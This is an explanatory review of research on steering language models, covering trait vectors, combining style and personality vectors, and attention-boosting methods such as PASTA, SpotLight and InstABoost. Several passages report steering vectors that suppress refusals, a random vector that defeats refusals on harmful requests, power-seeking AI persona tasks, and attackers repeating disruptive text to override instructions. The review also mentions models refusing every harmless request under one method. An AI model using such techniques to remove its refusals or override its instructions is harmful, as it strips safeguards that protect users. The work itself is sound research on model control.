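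Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the traits steering produces effectively match tendencies the models already have and affect the whole text, while the traits it doesn't are unusual or matter only in certain places. Rhyme, for example, matters most at the ends of lines. If this is right, it supports Kang and Kim's criticism of static vectors, because applying the same vector at every token suits a tone better than a rhyme scheme.

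The examples only partly fit the distinction between local traits and traits that affect the whole text. Rhetorical questions and emphatic capitals appear in only a few places, yet steering produced both well. It worked badly for a third-person perspective, which affects the whole text. Familiarity may matter more than whether the trait is local. If a model often writes rhetorical questions, the vector may only need to make them more likely, and the model can place them where they fit. Answering a question about exercise with a screenplay requires text very unlike what the model would normally write.

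### Moving to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then applied them to 125 summaries and 100 emails that the model had to write from source documents. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Header structure and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models. But tweet style, one of the least effective traits on the short questions, was expressed much more strongly in the new tasks.

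The rankings seem to depend on how naturally a trait fits the task, as well as on the vectors. With tweet style, for example, a model has more to tweet about when it summarizes a forum post than when it answers a question about coffee.

Differences in scoring may also explain part of the apparent loss. GPT-4.1-mini scored the trait from 0 to 100 on the short questions, while GPT-4o used different instructions and a scale from −2 to 2 on the summaries and emails. The layers and coefficients were also tuned on the short questions, so retuning them might have restored some of the weaker vectors. But the vectors would then need retuning for each kind of task, whereas a written preference needs no tuning.

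### Adding two vectors

Someone who wants concise, expert answers could build a vector for that combination or add the two vectors that already exist. Whether addition works depends partly on the angle between them. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, then their sum extends along each of them by

1 + c

When two trait vectors are at right angles, their cosine c is 0 and each trait gets its full push. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" at layer 14, so adding both would give each trait only 0.55 of its push. For "casual" and "empathetic" the cosine was 0.46, so adding both would give each trait 1.46 times its push, and the model might oversteer. Turning one of these two traits up and the other down leaves each with 0.54 of its push, a problem that *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also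 describes.

Unequal lengths make this worse. If the first vector has length 1, the second has length 3 and c is −0.45, the sum's component along the first is 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, so the combination pushes against the first trait. *ORBIT* found that trait vectors vary considerably in length and that different traits dominate at different depths.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable report on plain addition. Kang and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors for the language of the answer, for conciseness and for suppressing refusals, in four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at the layer where it worked best alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, that was layer 6 for language and layer 14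 for the other two.

Combining a language vector with one that suppresses refusals worked in all four models and outperformed a prompt asking for both. Combining language with conciseness worked less consistently and generally did worse than prompting. Combining all three again outperformed prompting, though results varied more between languages. The models often refused when prompted, so prompting is a weak baseline for any combination that includes suppressing refusals.

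Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are orthogonal, and point to a slight positive correlation between language and conciseness. The evidence is weak because they steered with only two pairs of vectors, both with cosines near 0. The correlation also appeared mainly at late layers, but they added these vectors at early and middle ones. Token counts could explain some of the difference, because the conciseness score depends on the number of tokens, and a brief answer in Korean may use as many as a longer one in English.

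### Adding style vectors

Subbiah and colleagues had less success with writing preferences. They compared several ways of combining two vectors, including one that removes from the second vector whatever it shares with the first. The table shows the average trait score, its change from steering for one trait at a time, and then coherence.

| Method | Qwen: trait score (change) | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score (change) | Llama: coherence |
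|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

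Every method, including removing the overlap between the vectors, weakened the traits by at least 15 points, and only the equal-length averages stayed above the coherence threshold of 75. The first three methods are more alike than they look, because all three add the vectors at different layers whenever the two traits have different best layers.

The tuning probably made some of this loss inevitable. Subbiah and colleagues had set each vector at or near the greatest strength that kept the text coherent, which left little room to add a second vector at full strength. Averaging the vectors avoids this problem by weakening each one. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 extends 1/n along each, and its length is 1/√n. With four such vectors, each trait gets a quarter of its original push, and the total push is half as long as for one trait.

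This arithmetic matches the results for up to four traits on summaries and emails. With equal-length averages, coherence rose and trait expression fell as the number of traits increased. With four traits, most methods either did not express the preferences or scored below zero. Subbiah and colleagues note that a higher coefficient might have helped the equal-length averages, but it would have to change with the number of traits.

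Several things could explain why these results differ from Kang and colleagues'. Language and refusal are very different properties, while rhyme, slang and screenplay format place competing demands on the same words. Kang and colleagues also judged success differently, choosing steering strengths by a score that combined the trait with relevance.

### Is a combination the sum of its parts?

A combined trait could also have a direction that no sum of the single-trait vectors matches. Zai and colleagues tested this using Jung's eight cognitive functions, which include examining the logic of an idea and exploring possibilities. Many psychologists dispute this scheme, but it provides traits to combine. The team generated self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, scored each character on all eight functions, and had the models play the characters.

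For a single function, they subtracted the average activations for the ten lowest-scoring characters from the average for the ten highest-scoring. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and computed a combined vector in the same way. They then found the weighted sum of the two single-function vectors closest to the combined vector, and measured the length of the difference, with the combined vector scaled to length 1.

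Over twelve pairs, the remainder averaged 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. With single vectors for unrelated functions, it was 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively. A remainder of 0.38 still corresponds to a cosine of about 0.93 between the combined vector and the best weighted sum, although Zai and colleagues call the remainder substantial. For the worst pair in Llama, the remainder was 0.65 and the cosine about 0.76.

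Some of this similarity comes from the method, because characters with a high total usually score high on at least one of the two functions. Some of the remainder may be noise, since each vector depends on only 20 characters. Zai and colleagues didn't steer with the weighted sums, so it is unclear whether the missing part affects the text. Still, the geometry gives little reason to think that a combined trait usually needs an entirely new direction.

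### Big Five vectors

In work on the Big Five personality traits, how the vector is computed matters a great deal. *Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta) compared three interventions in small Llama models. Only adding a difference-in-means vector reliably raised and lowered all five traits. Steering with a trained probe's direction, or removing a direction from the activations, gave partial control at best. *The Steerable Self*, a closely related abstract, reports that vector addition raised trait scores by about 25% at the best layer.

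This may help explain why other findings conflict. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) learned its directions by linear regression. These directions detected personality well and reliably shifted forced choices, but they had limited influence on open-ended writing or when the prompt contained other context. *Psychological steering of large language models* used mean differences, which beat an established personality prompt in open-ended writing in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the prompt and the vector beat either alone in 13 of the 14. So a direction that detects a personality trait accurately may still steer it poorly.

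Steering one trait also changed others. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model of the same size towards and away from each trait, then had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They also adjusted the vectors in several ways to reduce their overlap. The strictest method made every pair orthogonal (at right angles). The table shows the intended effect and the two largest side effects for Llama with the orthogonal vectors. Each number is a trait's rating when steering towards the target trait minus its rating when steering away from it, so it can range from −4 to 4.

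| Trait steered | Effect on that trait | Two largest side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | Extraversion 3.00, neuroticism −3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.89 | Agreeableness 2.56, neuroticism −2.00 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | Neuroticism −2.50, openness 1.88 |
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | Neuroticism −3.11, openness 2.89 |
| Neuroticism | 3.25 | Agreeableness −3.13, conscientiousness −2.50 |

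With the vectors at right angles to one another, the openness vector moved extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it moved openness. Its largest side effect before this adjustment was −3.5, so the adjustment reduced the interference only a little. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing the overlap between vectors doesn't make the traits independent in the model's behaviour.

Part of the reason is that making the trait vectors orthogonal to each other doesn't guarantee that each is orthogonal to everything the model uses to express the other traits. Suppose two trait vectors start 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. The strict method turns each of them 15 degrees outwards, so they end up 90 degrees apart. But the new first vector is only 75 degrees from the original second vector, with a cosine of 0.26. If the original second vector was a good direction for its trait,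 the new first vector still pushes towards that trait.

The traits themselves may also be hard to separate in text. A warm, curious answer probably looks open, agreeable and emotionally stable, whether a vector or a prompt produced it. Bhandari and colleagues didn't run the same test with prompts, so their results don't show how much of the interference is specific to steering.

They also report that fluency fell after the vectors were adjusted. The score for high extraversion, for example, dropped from 4.9 to 3.8. However, the scores for the unadjusted vectors came from an earlier paper. For openness, fluency fell about as much with the gentler adjustments as with the strict one, although the gentler ones left much of the overlap in place. If removing the overlap caused the drop, we would expect a larger drop with the strict adjustment.

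Another of Bhandari and colleagues' adjustments removes overlaps one vector at a time. It made the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors lower the traits they should have raised. They attribute this to the order in which the adjustment processes the vectors, but subtracting an overlap can't reverse a vector. Their diagnostics list one vector with a retention of −1.00, which suggests an exact reversal. Some standard software for this calculation flips signs arbitrarily, which seems a likelier cause.

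*PERSONA* (2026) reports much weaker interference. Its trait vectors were nearly orthogonal from the start. Raising the coefficient of a "nervous" vector from 0 to 2 increased the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8. It also increased the score for carelessness, a correlated trait, from 2.8 to 18.2, a rise about 18% as large. This is only one pair of traits, however, whereas Bhandari and colleagues looked for the largest side effect among four other traits. Both results can be right if some pairs of traits are much easier to separate than others.

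A trait that is hard to steer with a vector in one model may be easy to steer in another, as results for neuroticism show. In Sheta's small Llama models, neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. In Bhandari and colleagues' Mistral model, the difference ranged from −1.0 to 0.7, depending on how they had adjusted the vectors. In their Llama model, it was at least 2.75 with every version.

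### One vector per trait, or what a vector can express?

Preparing a vector for a single trait that someone has thought of is no longer very difficult. *Persona vectors monitoring and controlling character traits* describes a pipeline that generates the contrasting prompts automatically from only the trait and a description of it. But even with a vector for every concept, steering wasn't competitive on AxBench, the benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025. In the results that Jin and colleagues collected, difference-in-means scored less than a third as high as prompting on both Gemma 2 models.

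A fixed vector can express more than that gap suggests. HyperSteer also adds one unchanging vector throughout an answer, and it scored slightly above prompting on concepts from its training. For many of these concepts, there must be a much better vector than the one found by subtracting averages. However, HyperSteer can choose a different vector for each prompt, so its success doesn't show that one vector per concept is enough. A vector that works well on average can still push the model the wrong way on individual prompts.

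HyperSteer did worse than prompting on new concepts. The loss comes from how its vectors are prepared, since the network that produces them had to generalise from the concepts it was trained on. FLAS and MetaSteer have since beaten prompting on AxBench, and both accept a written description of a new concept. Neither needs a separate vector for each trait, but both give up the fixed vector that lets ordinary steering use so little compute.

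Preparation becomes a serious problem when traits have to be combined. Subbiah and colleagues' 36 preferences form 630 pairs and 58,905 sets of four. If the best steering strengths change with every combination and type of task, nobody can tune them all in advance. A user who prompts the model can add a trait by writing another sentence, although the model may not follow every instruction.

The traits most likely to be beyond any constant vector are those that require different things at different points in a text, such as rhyme, or for different questions, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. But the evidence for this limit comes only from difference-in-means vectors at one or two layers of small models. For rhyme, one could test the limit by training a constant vector directly to make the model rhyme, trying it at every layer, and comparing it with a method like FLAS that can change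 direction at every token. If the best constant vector still failed where FLAS succeeded, computing the vector from better examples wouldn't help.

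## How does attention-level steering work?

A model may give a written instruction too little weight, especially if the prompt is long or contains conflicting material. PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all try to fix this by raising the share of attention that goes to the instruction span. They use the same arithmetic and differ mainly in how much they raise that share and in which attention heads.

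### Raising the instruction's share of attention

In the softmax, adding a bias B to a token's attention score multiplies that token's numerator, the exponential of its score, by M = e^B. If the instruction span holds a share s of a head's attention, multiplying the numerators of all its tokens by M changes the share to

s' = Ms / (Ms + 1 − s)

PASTA is the oldest of the three methods. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, reduce attention to everything outside the span. If A_j is the original attention weight of token j, the new weight is

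A_j / C inside the span, and 0.01 · A_j / C outside it

where C makes the weights add up to 1 again. Only the ratios between tokens matter, so this has the same effect as multiplying the instruction's numerators by 100. PASTA does this only in selected heads.

InstABoost, the method of Guardieiro and colleagues, adds one constant to the instruction's scores in every head of every layer:

S'_j = S_j + B for each token j in the span

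They tune M = e^B between 1 and 20 for each task.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, also steer every head and layer, but with a bias that varies. For each head and each new token, SpotLight measures the instruction's current share ψ and compares it with a target. If the share is too low, the method computes

S'_j = S_j + log(ψ_target / ψ) for each token j in the span

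If the share already meets the target, SpotLight leaves the scores alone.

Suppose the instruction holds 10% of a head's attention. InstABoost with M = 10 raises the instruction's numerators from 0.1 to 1 and leaves the other 0.9 unchanged, so the instruction's new share is 1/1.9, or about 53%. PASTA leaves the instruction's 0.1 unchanged and cuts the rest from 0.9 to 0.009, so the share is 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. SpotLight with a target of 30% multiplies the instruction's numerators by 3, so the share is 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

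SpotLight misses its target because raising the instruction's numerators also raises the total that the softmax divides by. Reaching exactly 30% would take a factor of about 3.9. In general, the new share is

ψ_new = ψ_target / (1 + ψ_target − ψ)

Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the resulting share of attention always lies between ψ_target / (1 + ψ_target) and ψ_target. For a target of 30%, the range is 23% to 30%. For the 10% target in their experiments, it is 9.1% to 10%, so the error hardly matters.

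The methods differ even more when the original share is very low or already high.

| Original share | InstABoost, M = 10 | PASTA, in a steered head | SpotLight, target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 23% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 25% |
| 40% | 87% | 99% | 40% |

### Which heads should be steered?

To choose heads for PASTA, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on about 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. They ranked the heads by the resulting performance and kept those that came near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B performed best when they steered 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads.

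In one task, the model reads a short biography and must return the person's occupation in JSON. The table shows how often LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON, and how often that JSON contained the right occupation.

| Method | Valid JSON (%) | Right occupation in JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.9 | 73.6 |
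| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 |
| PASTA, heads chosen with this task included | 96.6 | 85.1 |

With heads chosen on other tasks, PASTA improved the format but produced fewer correct answers than the plain prompt. With GPT-J, another early model, PASTA raised the rate of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the rate of correct occupations from 25.1% to 18.6%, even though the choice of heads took this task into account. This looks like oversteering, with the formatting instruction drawing attention away from the biography. Steering every head made LLaMA-7B worse at producing JSON than no steering.

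SpotLight and InstABoost steer every head rather than a selected subset, which may work because they steer less strongly than PASTA. In a head that gives the instruction 1% of its attention, PASTA's factor of 100 raises that to 50%, which probably disrupts whatever the head normally does. A factor of 10 raises it only to 9%. Guardieiro and colleagues argue for this reason that a modest constant bias makes it unnecessary to choose heads.

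That argument doesn't cover SpotLight, which steers most strongly where the instruction gets the least attention. However, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that their method worked best when it steered all heads in all layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering only one head or all the heads in a single layer gave erratic results that were often worse than no steering.

### How much does SpotLight help?

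Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 42% to 51% with SpotLight, compared with 44% with PASTA.

These starting scores look low. Kang and Kim measured 73.5% for the same unsteered model, even though they rewrote the IFEval prompts in a similar way and scored them more strictly. In their reimplementation, SpotLight raised the score by only about 3 points with a 10% target and lowered it by about 14 with a 30% target. Venkateswaran and Contractor, however, found that IFEval scores stayed fairly stable as they varied the target. SpotLight's benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup, and some of the original gain may come from a weak baseline.

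The prompt in the original refusal experiments included an instruction to reply "I cannot answer" to questions on certain topics and to treat all others normally. As the target rose, models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request in one test set. The emphasised span included the words "cannot answer", so the models may have used them regardless of the question's topic.

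### Instructions and context as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the benefits and risks with Logicbreaks, an idealised model of how a transformer applies rules. The model's state is a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0). When certain facts are true, a rule marks other facts as true. Some rules come from the instruction, and competing rules come from everything else, including the user's message and the text written so far.

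The theorems need strong assumptions. Before the boost, every rule whose conditions hold has the same attention score, and all other rules score so much lower that they receive almost no attention. The boost must be smaller than this gap in scores, or it could promote instruction rules that don't apply. Each rule changes the state in proportion to its attention weight, multiplied by a constant μ. A fact then counts as true if its value is at least 2/3 and as false if it is at most 1/3.

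Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply. Ignoring the tiny amount of attention that goes to the other rules, the weights after the boost are

instruction rule: e^B / (m·e^B + k)

competing rule: 1 / (m·e^B + k)

With m = 2 and k = 18, the instruction starts with 2/20, or 10%, of the attention. A boost of e^B = 10 raises this to 20/38, or 53%, as in the earlier example. Each competing rule's weight falls from 1/20 to 1/38.

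A competing rule that tries to erase a true fact, or to insert one that doesn't follow from the instruction, must therefore push 38/20 = 1.9 times as hard. The general factor is

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

and it can't exceed e^B. This is less protection than the tenfold boost might suggest, because the competing rules still outnumber the instruction rules by nine to one.

The boost protects better against a competing rule that would stop an instruction rule from adding its own fact, because it strengthens the instruction rule and weakens the competing rule at the same time. With μ = 20, the strength the competing rule needs to block the instruction rule rises from at least 0.67 to about 9.4, roughly 14 times as much.

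The boost also weakens context that the answer needs. Suppose the user's message supplies a rule that should add a fact about the task. Before the boost, the rule contributes 20/20 = 1, which is enough to make the fact true. Afterwards, it contributes 20/38 = 0.53, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so the model may fail to use the fact. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that all the intended rules still work as long as μ / (m·e^B + k) stays above 2/3 by a small margin for error. But the boost weakens all competing rules alike, so a larger B makes the model better at resisting harmful rules and worse at using helpful ones.

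They tested these predictions on a model trained to solve artificial logic problems. With a larger bias, an attacker usually had to repeat a disruptive piece of text more often to cause an error. Accuracy on problems without such text fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5, a boost of about 12. The test shows that the theory can describe a trained model, but these problems consist of exactly the kind of simple rules that the theory assumes. It is unclear how well the theory applies to a request for a sympathetic email.

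Guardieiro and colleagues also use the theory to criticise SpotLight, proving that a high target can leave too little attention for useful context. The proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention reaches the target, but under Venkateswaran and Contractor's formula, a boosted share usually falls short. Context must therefore start to be suppressed at a higher target than the theorem predicts. In the 10% example, SpotLight leaves 75% of the attention for the context, while InstABoost leaves only 47%. The criticism is more convincing for heads that barely attend to the instruction, where SpotLight increases attention to it more than InstABoost does.

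### How can a constant bias follow a changing text?

InstABoost uses a fixed bias, but the bias's effect changes because each new token has its own query, key and value. The boost multiplies the attention weights of all instruction tokens by the same factor, so it preserves the proportions the query sets among them.

Suppose a model is answering the earlier IFEval prompt for two comma-free jokes separated by asterisks. In the middle of the first joke, a head gives 8% of its attention to the words about commas and 2% to those about asterisks. A boost of 10 raises these shares to 42% and 11%. At the end of the joke, the head might give 1% to the words about commas and 9% to those about asterisks, which the same boost raises to 5% and 47%.

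The head's output is an average of values weighted by these shares, so the boost pushes the output in a different direction at each point, whereas a constant steering vector added to the residual stream would push in the same direction both times. PASTA's push can also change direction in the heads it steers, and SpotLight also varies the strength of its push.

This flexibility comes from the model's own queries, which limits what the boost can correct. If a query matches the words about commas when the asterisks are due, all three methods amplify that mistake. They can increase attention to the instruction as a whole, but they have no separate way of determining which part of it matters next.

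A constant bias can also have less effect as the text grows. Suppose the instruction has 20 tokens, the rest of the prompt has 180, and a head attends to all of them equally. The instruction gets 10% of the attention, which InstABoost raises to 53%. After the model has written another 1,800 tokens, the instruction gets only 1%, which the same boost raises to 9%. SpotLight increases its bias to compensate, so the instruction's share falls only from 25% to 23%. The number of competing rules in the Logicbreaks theory also grows with every step. With k = 198 instead of 18, the boost makes erasing a fact only 1.09 times as hard. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the actual decline may be much smaller.

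Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on five-request conversations with instructions only at the start. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Users without access to the model's internals can get a similar benefit by repeating the instructions with every request, which in a related comparison reduced the unsteered model's drop from about 20% to about 5%. Most of the responses were fairly short, so the experiments provide less evidence about long answers.

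### Choosing the words to emphasise

All these methods require the user to specify which tokens to emphasise. That is easy if the instruction is a separate system prompt. IFEval prompts often mix tasks and instructions, so Venkateswaran and Contractor used a language model to rewrite them with the instructions in a list at the end. Someone using SpotLight on ordinary prompts would need a similar step, which could introduce errors.

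The span can also contain evidence instead of an instruction. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, SpotLight emphasised the two supporting facts and raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 54% to 59%. But the dataset supplied the location of those facts, while the unsteered model had to find them among ten paragraphs. The gain therefore shows how much emphasis can help once someone has found the evidence.

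With AutoPASTA, a person no longer has to mark the span. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method for answering questions about a supplied text.

1. Ask the model to copy out the sentence that best supports an answer.
2. Use a small separate model to find the sentence in the original text that is closest in meaning. This prevents a copying error from carrying over into the next step.
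3. Ask the original question again, and use PASTA to emphasise the chosen sentence while the model answers.

For questions that need several facts, AutoPASTA picks a sentence for each. One question was about the length of the tidal estuary on which Branford, Connecticut, lies. Vicuna, an older 7-billion-parameter model, answered "Long Island Sound" when prompted directly and "110 miles" with AutoPASTA. On two question sets, Llama 3 70B's exact-match score was about 9% higher on average with AutoPASTA than when the experimenters only added the chosen sentence to the prompt, so attention steering contributed something beyond finding the right sentence.

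AutoPASTA also needs fewer tests to choose which heads to steer. It first tests whole layers, then tests individual heads only in the best-performing layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each and a shortlist of six layers, this takes 224 tests instead of 1,024.

The emphasis still stays on the same sentence throughout the answer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes methods that let a model shift the emphasis as it writes. In Self-Selected Attention Span, the model specifies which parts of the text it needs, and the software restricts its attention to them. GazeVLM, a model that also processes images, writes a tag with the coordinates of the region to examine. During training, each tag reduces attention to the rest of the image until the model closes it. With these methods, the chosen span can change as the text develops, but the model needs additional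 training to learn to specify spans.

### When emphasis isn't enough

These methods depend on words in the prompt, so a user who can recognise a writing style but can't describe it has no instruction to emphasise. That user could still compute a steering vector from examples of the style. Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only behaviours that simple instructions can express. It is unclear whether the method works for abstract tasks that need longer explanations or that were rare in the training data.

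Even a clear instruction may not help if the model lacks the ability to follow it. On ComplexBench, a set of tasks with several kinds of requirement, SpotLight helped most with structure, such as templates and punctuation, but not with requirements such as being helpful or supportive.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the capitalisation of a prompt. Capitalising the relevant words in otherwise lowercase text drew more attention to those words in every non-reasoning language model they tested, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy. Alternating capitals and lowercase letters also drew attention and sometimes made the answers worse. Capitalisation can change how the software splits words into tokens, so odd spelling may have caused some of the errors. Still, the results are another reason not to treat a rise in attention as proof that a steering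 method works.

The methods also need access to the model's attention scores, which users of commercial models usually don't have. SpotLight runs the softmax twice, once to measure the instruction's share and once after adding the bias. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that this made answers take 3% to 33% longer, and that the method used more memory because it ruled out some caching optimisations. Kang and Kim add that changing attention scores is incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used program that speeds up attention by never storing the full table of scores. Their method avoids this by scaling the stored keys instead.

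## Which kind of steering does better on the same tasks?

Few experiments have tested hidden-state and attention-level steering on the same tasks. The broadest is in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which introduced InstABoost and compared it on 15 tasks with hidden-state methods and with the written instruction alone. A later version of the paper, which includes the Logicbreaks theory, added PASTA and SpotLight to the comparison. InstABoost beat the hidden-state methods on most tasks, but much of its lead came from the written instruction, which those methods almost certainly didn't receive.

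### The 15-task experiment

In six of the tasks, the model had to answer 50 questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, while expressing anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Four more tested whether it would answer multiple-choice and open questions as an AI that seeks power or wealth. Two were the question-answering sets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and one asked for less toxic continuations of a text. The last two measured compliance with harmful requests. The main model was Llama 3 8B Instruct.

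All five hidden-state methods derive their directions from contrasting examples. Four of them use, respectively, the difference in means, the weights of a probe, the first principal component of the positive examples' activations, and the first principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples. The fifth, projection, removes the difference-in-means direction from the activations instead of adding it.

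Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the methods on held-out examples. They tried layers 13 to 18 and strengths from 0.1 to 1 for the added vectors, and targets from 10% to 30% for SpotLight. They left PASTA at its original strength. A language model scored fluency from 0 to 2, and for each task they looked for the setting with the most successes among those with an average fluency of at least 1.

The table shows the average success rate for each type of task except harmful requests. The last column gives average fluency on the emotion tasks.

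| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity | Fluency (emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.590 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.015 | 0.527 | 0.575 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Probe direction | 0.580 | 0.270 | 0.590 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Principal component, positive examples | 0.315 | 0.040 | 0.535 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
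| Principal component, differences | 0.585 | 0.050 | 0.520 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| Projection | 0.230 | 0.047 | 0.570 | 0.40 | 1.97 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.58 | 1.81 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.62 | 1.74 |

These averages come from the task-by-task results because the paper's summary table contains an error. Its rows for difference-in-means and for the principal component of the differences are identical, although the text describes two different calculations. The actual scores for the principal component of the differences, including the 0.585 on AI persona, appear in the row for the principal component of the positive examples.

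SpotLight's lead over InstABoost on emotion comes mostly from anger, where SpotLight succeeded 100% of the time and InstABoost 78%. InstABoost scored 88% on anger in the earlier version of the paper, so scores on a single task can evidently change by ten points between runs.

### How much of the lead is the instruction?

The appendices treat the vector and the instruction as alternative interventions, and the scores fit that reading. On the surprise task, the instruction alone worked every time, while steering with the principal component of the positive examples worked only 4% of the time, although the answers were fluent. If the model had also been told to sound surprised in those runs, it would almost certainly have done better.

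The gap between InstABoost and the best hidden-state method combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of boosting it. On AI persona, the instruction alone accounts for 0.275 of the 0.340 gap, and boosting adds 0.065. On emotion, the instruction accounts for 0.166 and boosting for 0.187. On question answering and toxicity, boosting adds nothing.

Boosting helped most when the model followed the instruction only some of the time. It raised success from 0.50 to 0.92 for fear, from 0.60 to 0.94 for sadness and from 0.38 to 0.66 for joy. For disgust and surprise, the instruction alone already scored 0.98 and 1.00. These results are good evidence that adding attention-level steering to a prompt helps, but they don't show that attention is a better place to intervene than the residual stream. Testing that would require combining the vectors with the instruction too.

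The hidden-state baselines look weak for other reasons. Difference-in-means scored 0.015 on AI persona, well below the unsteered model's 0.160. A tuned vector should be able to roughly match the unsteered score, because at low strength it barely changes the model. In the published examples, the steered model often refused to answer or to pick an option, so the vector had probably captured something other than a desire for power or wealth. Projection was unlikely to work on emotion, because removing the "joy" direction can hardly make a model more joyful.

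The tuning didn't reliably exclude broken text either. For surprise, the chosen difference-in-means vector had a fluency of 0.20, far below the lower limit of 1, and succeeded only 6% of the time. In the published example, the model repeats that something is "actually a computer, because it's a joke" until the answer ends. With 50 questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop from the held-out examples.

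### Where vectors came out ahead

Difference-in-means succeeded in steering toward joy 90% of the time, compared with 66% for InstABoost and 68% for SpotLight, but its fluency score was lower (1.16, compared with 1.76 and 1.78). When asked who painted the Mona Lisa, the steered model exclaimed that it was a bot and hadn't painted it, and never mentioned Leonardo. An answer like this can count as a success because the success score measures only emotion.

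The ranking also changed with the model. Gemma 7B followed the persona instructions less well, scoring 0.455 with the instruction alone, 0.50 with the probe direction and 0.60 with InstABoost. On open questions about power, the probe direction scored 0.58, level with PASTA and above InstABoost's 0.34. But on emotion, the best hidden-state method averaged 0.18, compared with 0.89 for the instruction and 0.99 for InstABoost.

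The scores on harmful requests are much harder to interpret. In the earlier version, a random vector scored highest in this category with 0.825, ahead of InstABoost with 0.781 and the best real vector with 0.662. A random vector represents no concept, so its high score suggests that anything that disrupts the model's usual refusals will score well. On one of the two sets of requests, the random vector's fluency was 1.06, barely above the limit. In Qwen2.5 7B it had almost no effect, so the result may be specific to Llama or to the strength chosen. The later version leaves the random vector out of its baselines. There, the probe direction beat InstABoost on one set, 0.80 to 0.64, and lost on the other, 0.43 to 0.52. Because a random vector could score so well on this measure, neither result is strong evidence of which method steers better.

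The toxicity score has a similar weakness. A continuation counts as a success if a classifier rates its toxicity below 0.5, so a refusal to continue the text would usually count too. In the published example, both the instruction and InstABoost produced a refusal.

### Broken text and ignored questions

As the strength of a hidden-state vector increased, success rose and fluency fell sharply. Guardieiro and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to activations unlike those that later layers normally receive. They expect InstABoost to disturb the text less because it only reweights the model's own value vectors. Most of the emotion results fit that expectation, but on harmful requests InstABoost's fluency fell to about 1.4 in Gemma and 1.2 in Qwen.

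SpotLight typically failed by giving answers that were less relevant to the question. It shifts attention to the instruction, and some of that attention comes from the question's tokens. When the model was steered toward sadness with SpotLight and asked for the world's longest river, it sighed, described its heavy heart and named no river in the published excerpt. The InstABoost excerpt doesn't name one either, but the excerpts for PASTA and the plain instruction both mention the Nile.

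The tuning may have made this worse because it set a minimum for fluency but not for relevance. It could therefore have selected a high target that produced fluent, sad text that didn't answer the prompt. Kang and Kim show how much the target matters in a test where Llama 3.1 8B must solve school maths problems and present the answers in a required format.
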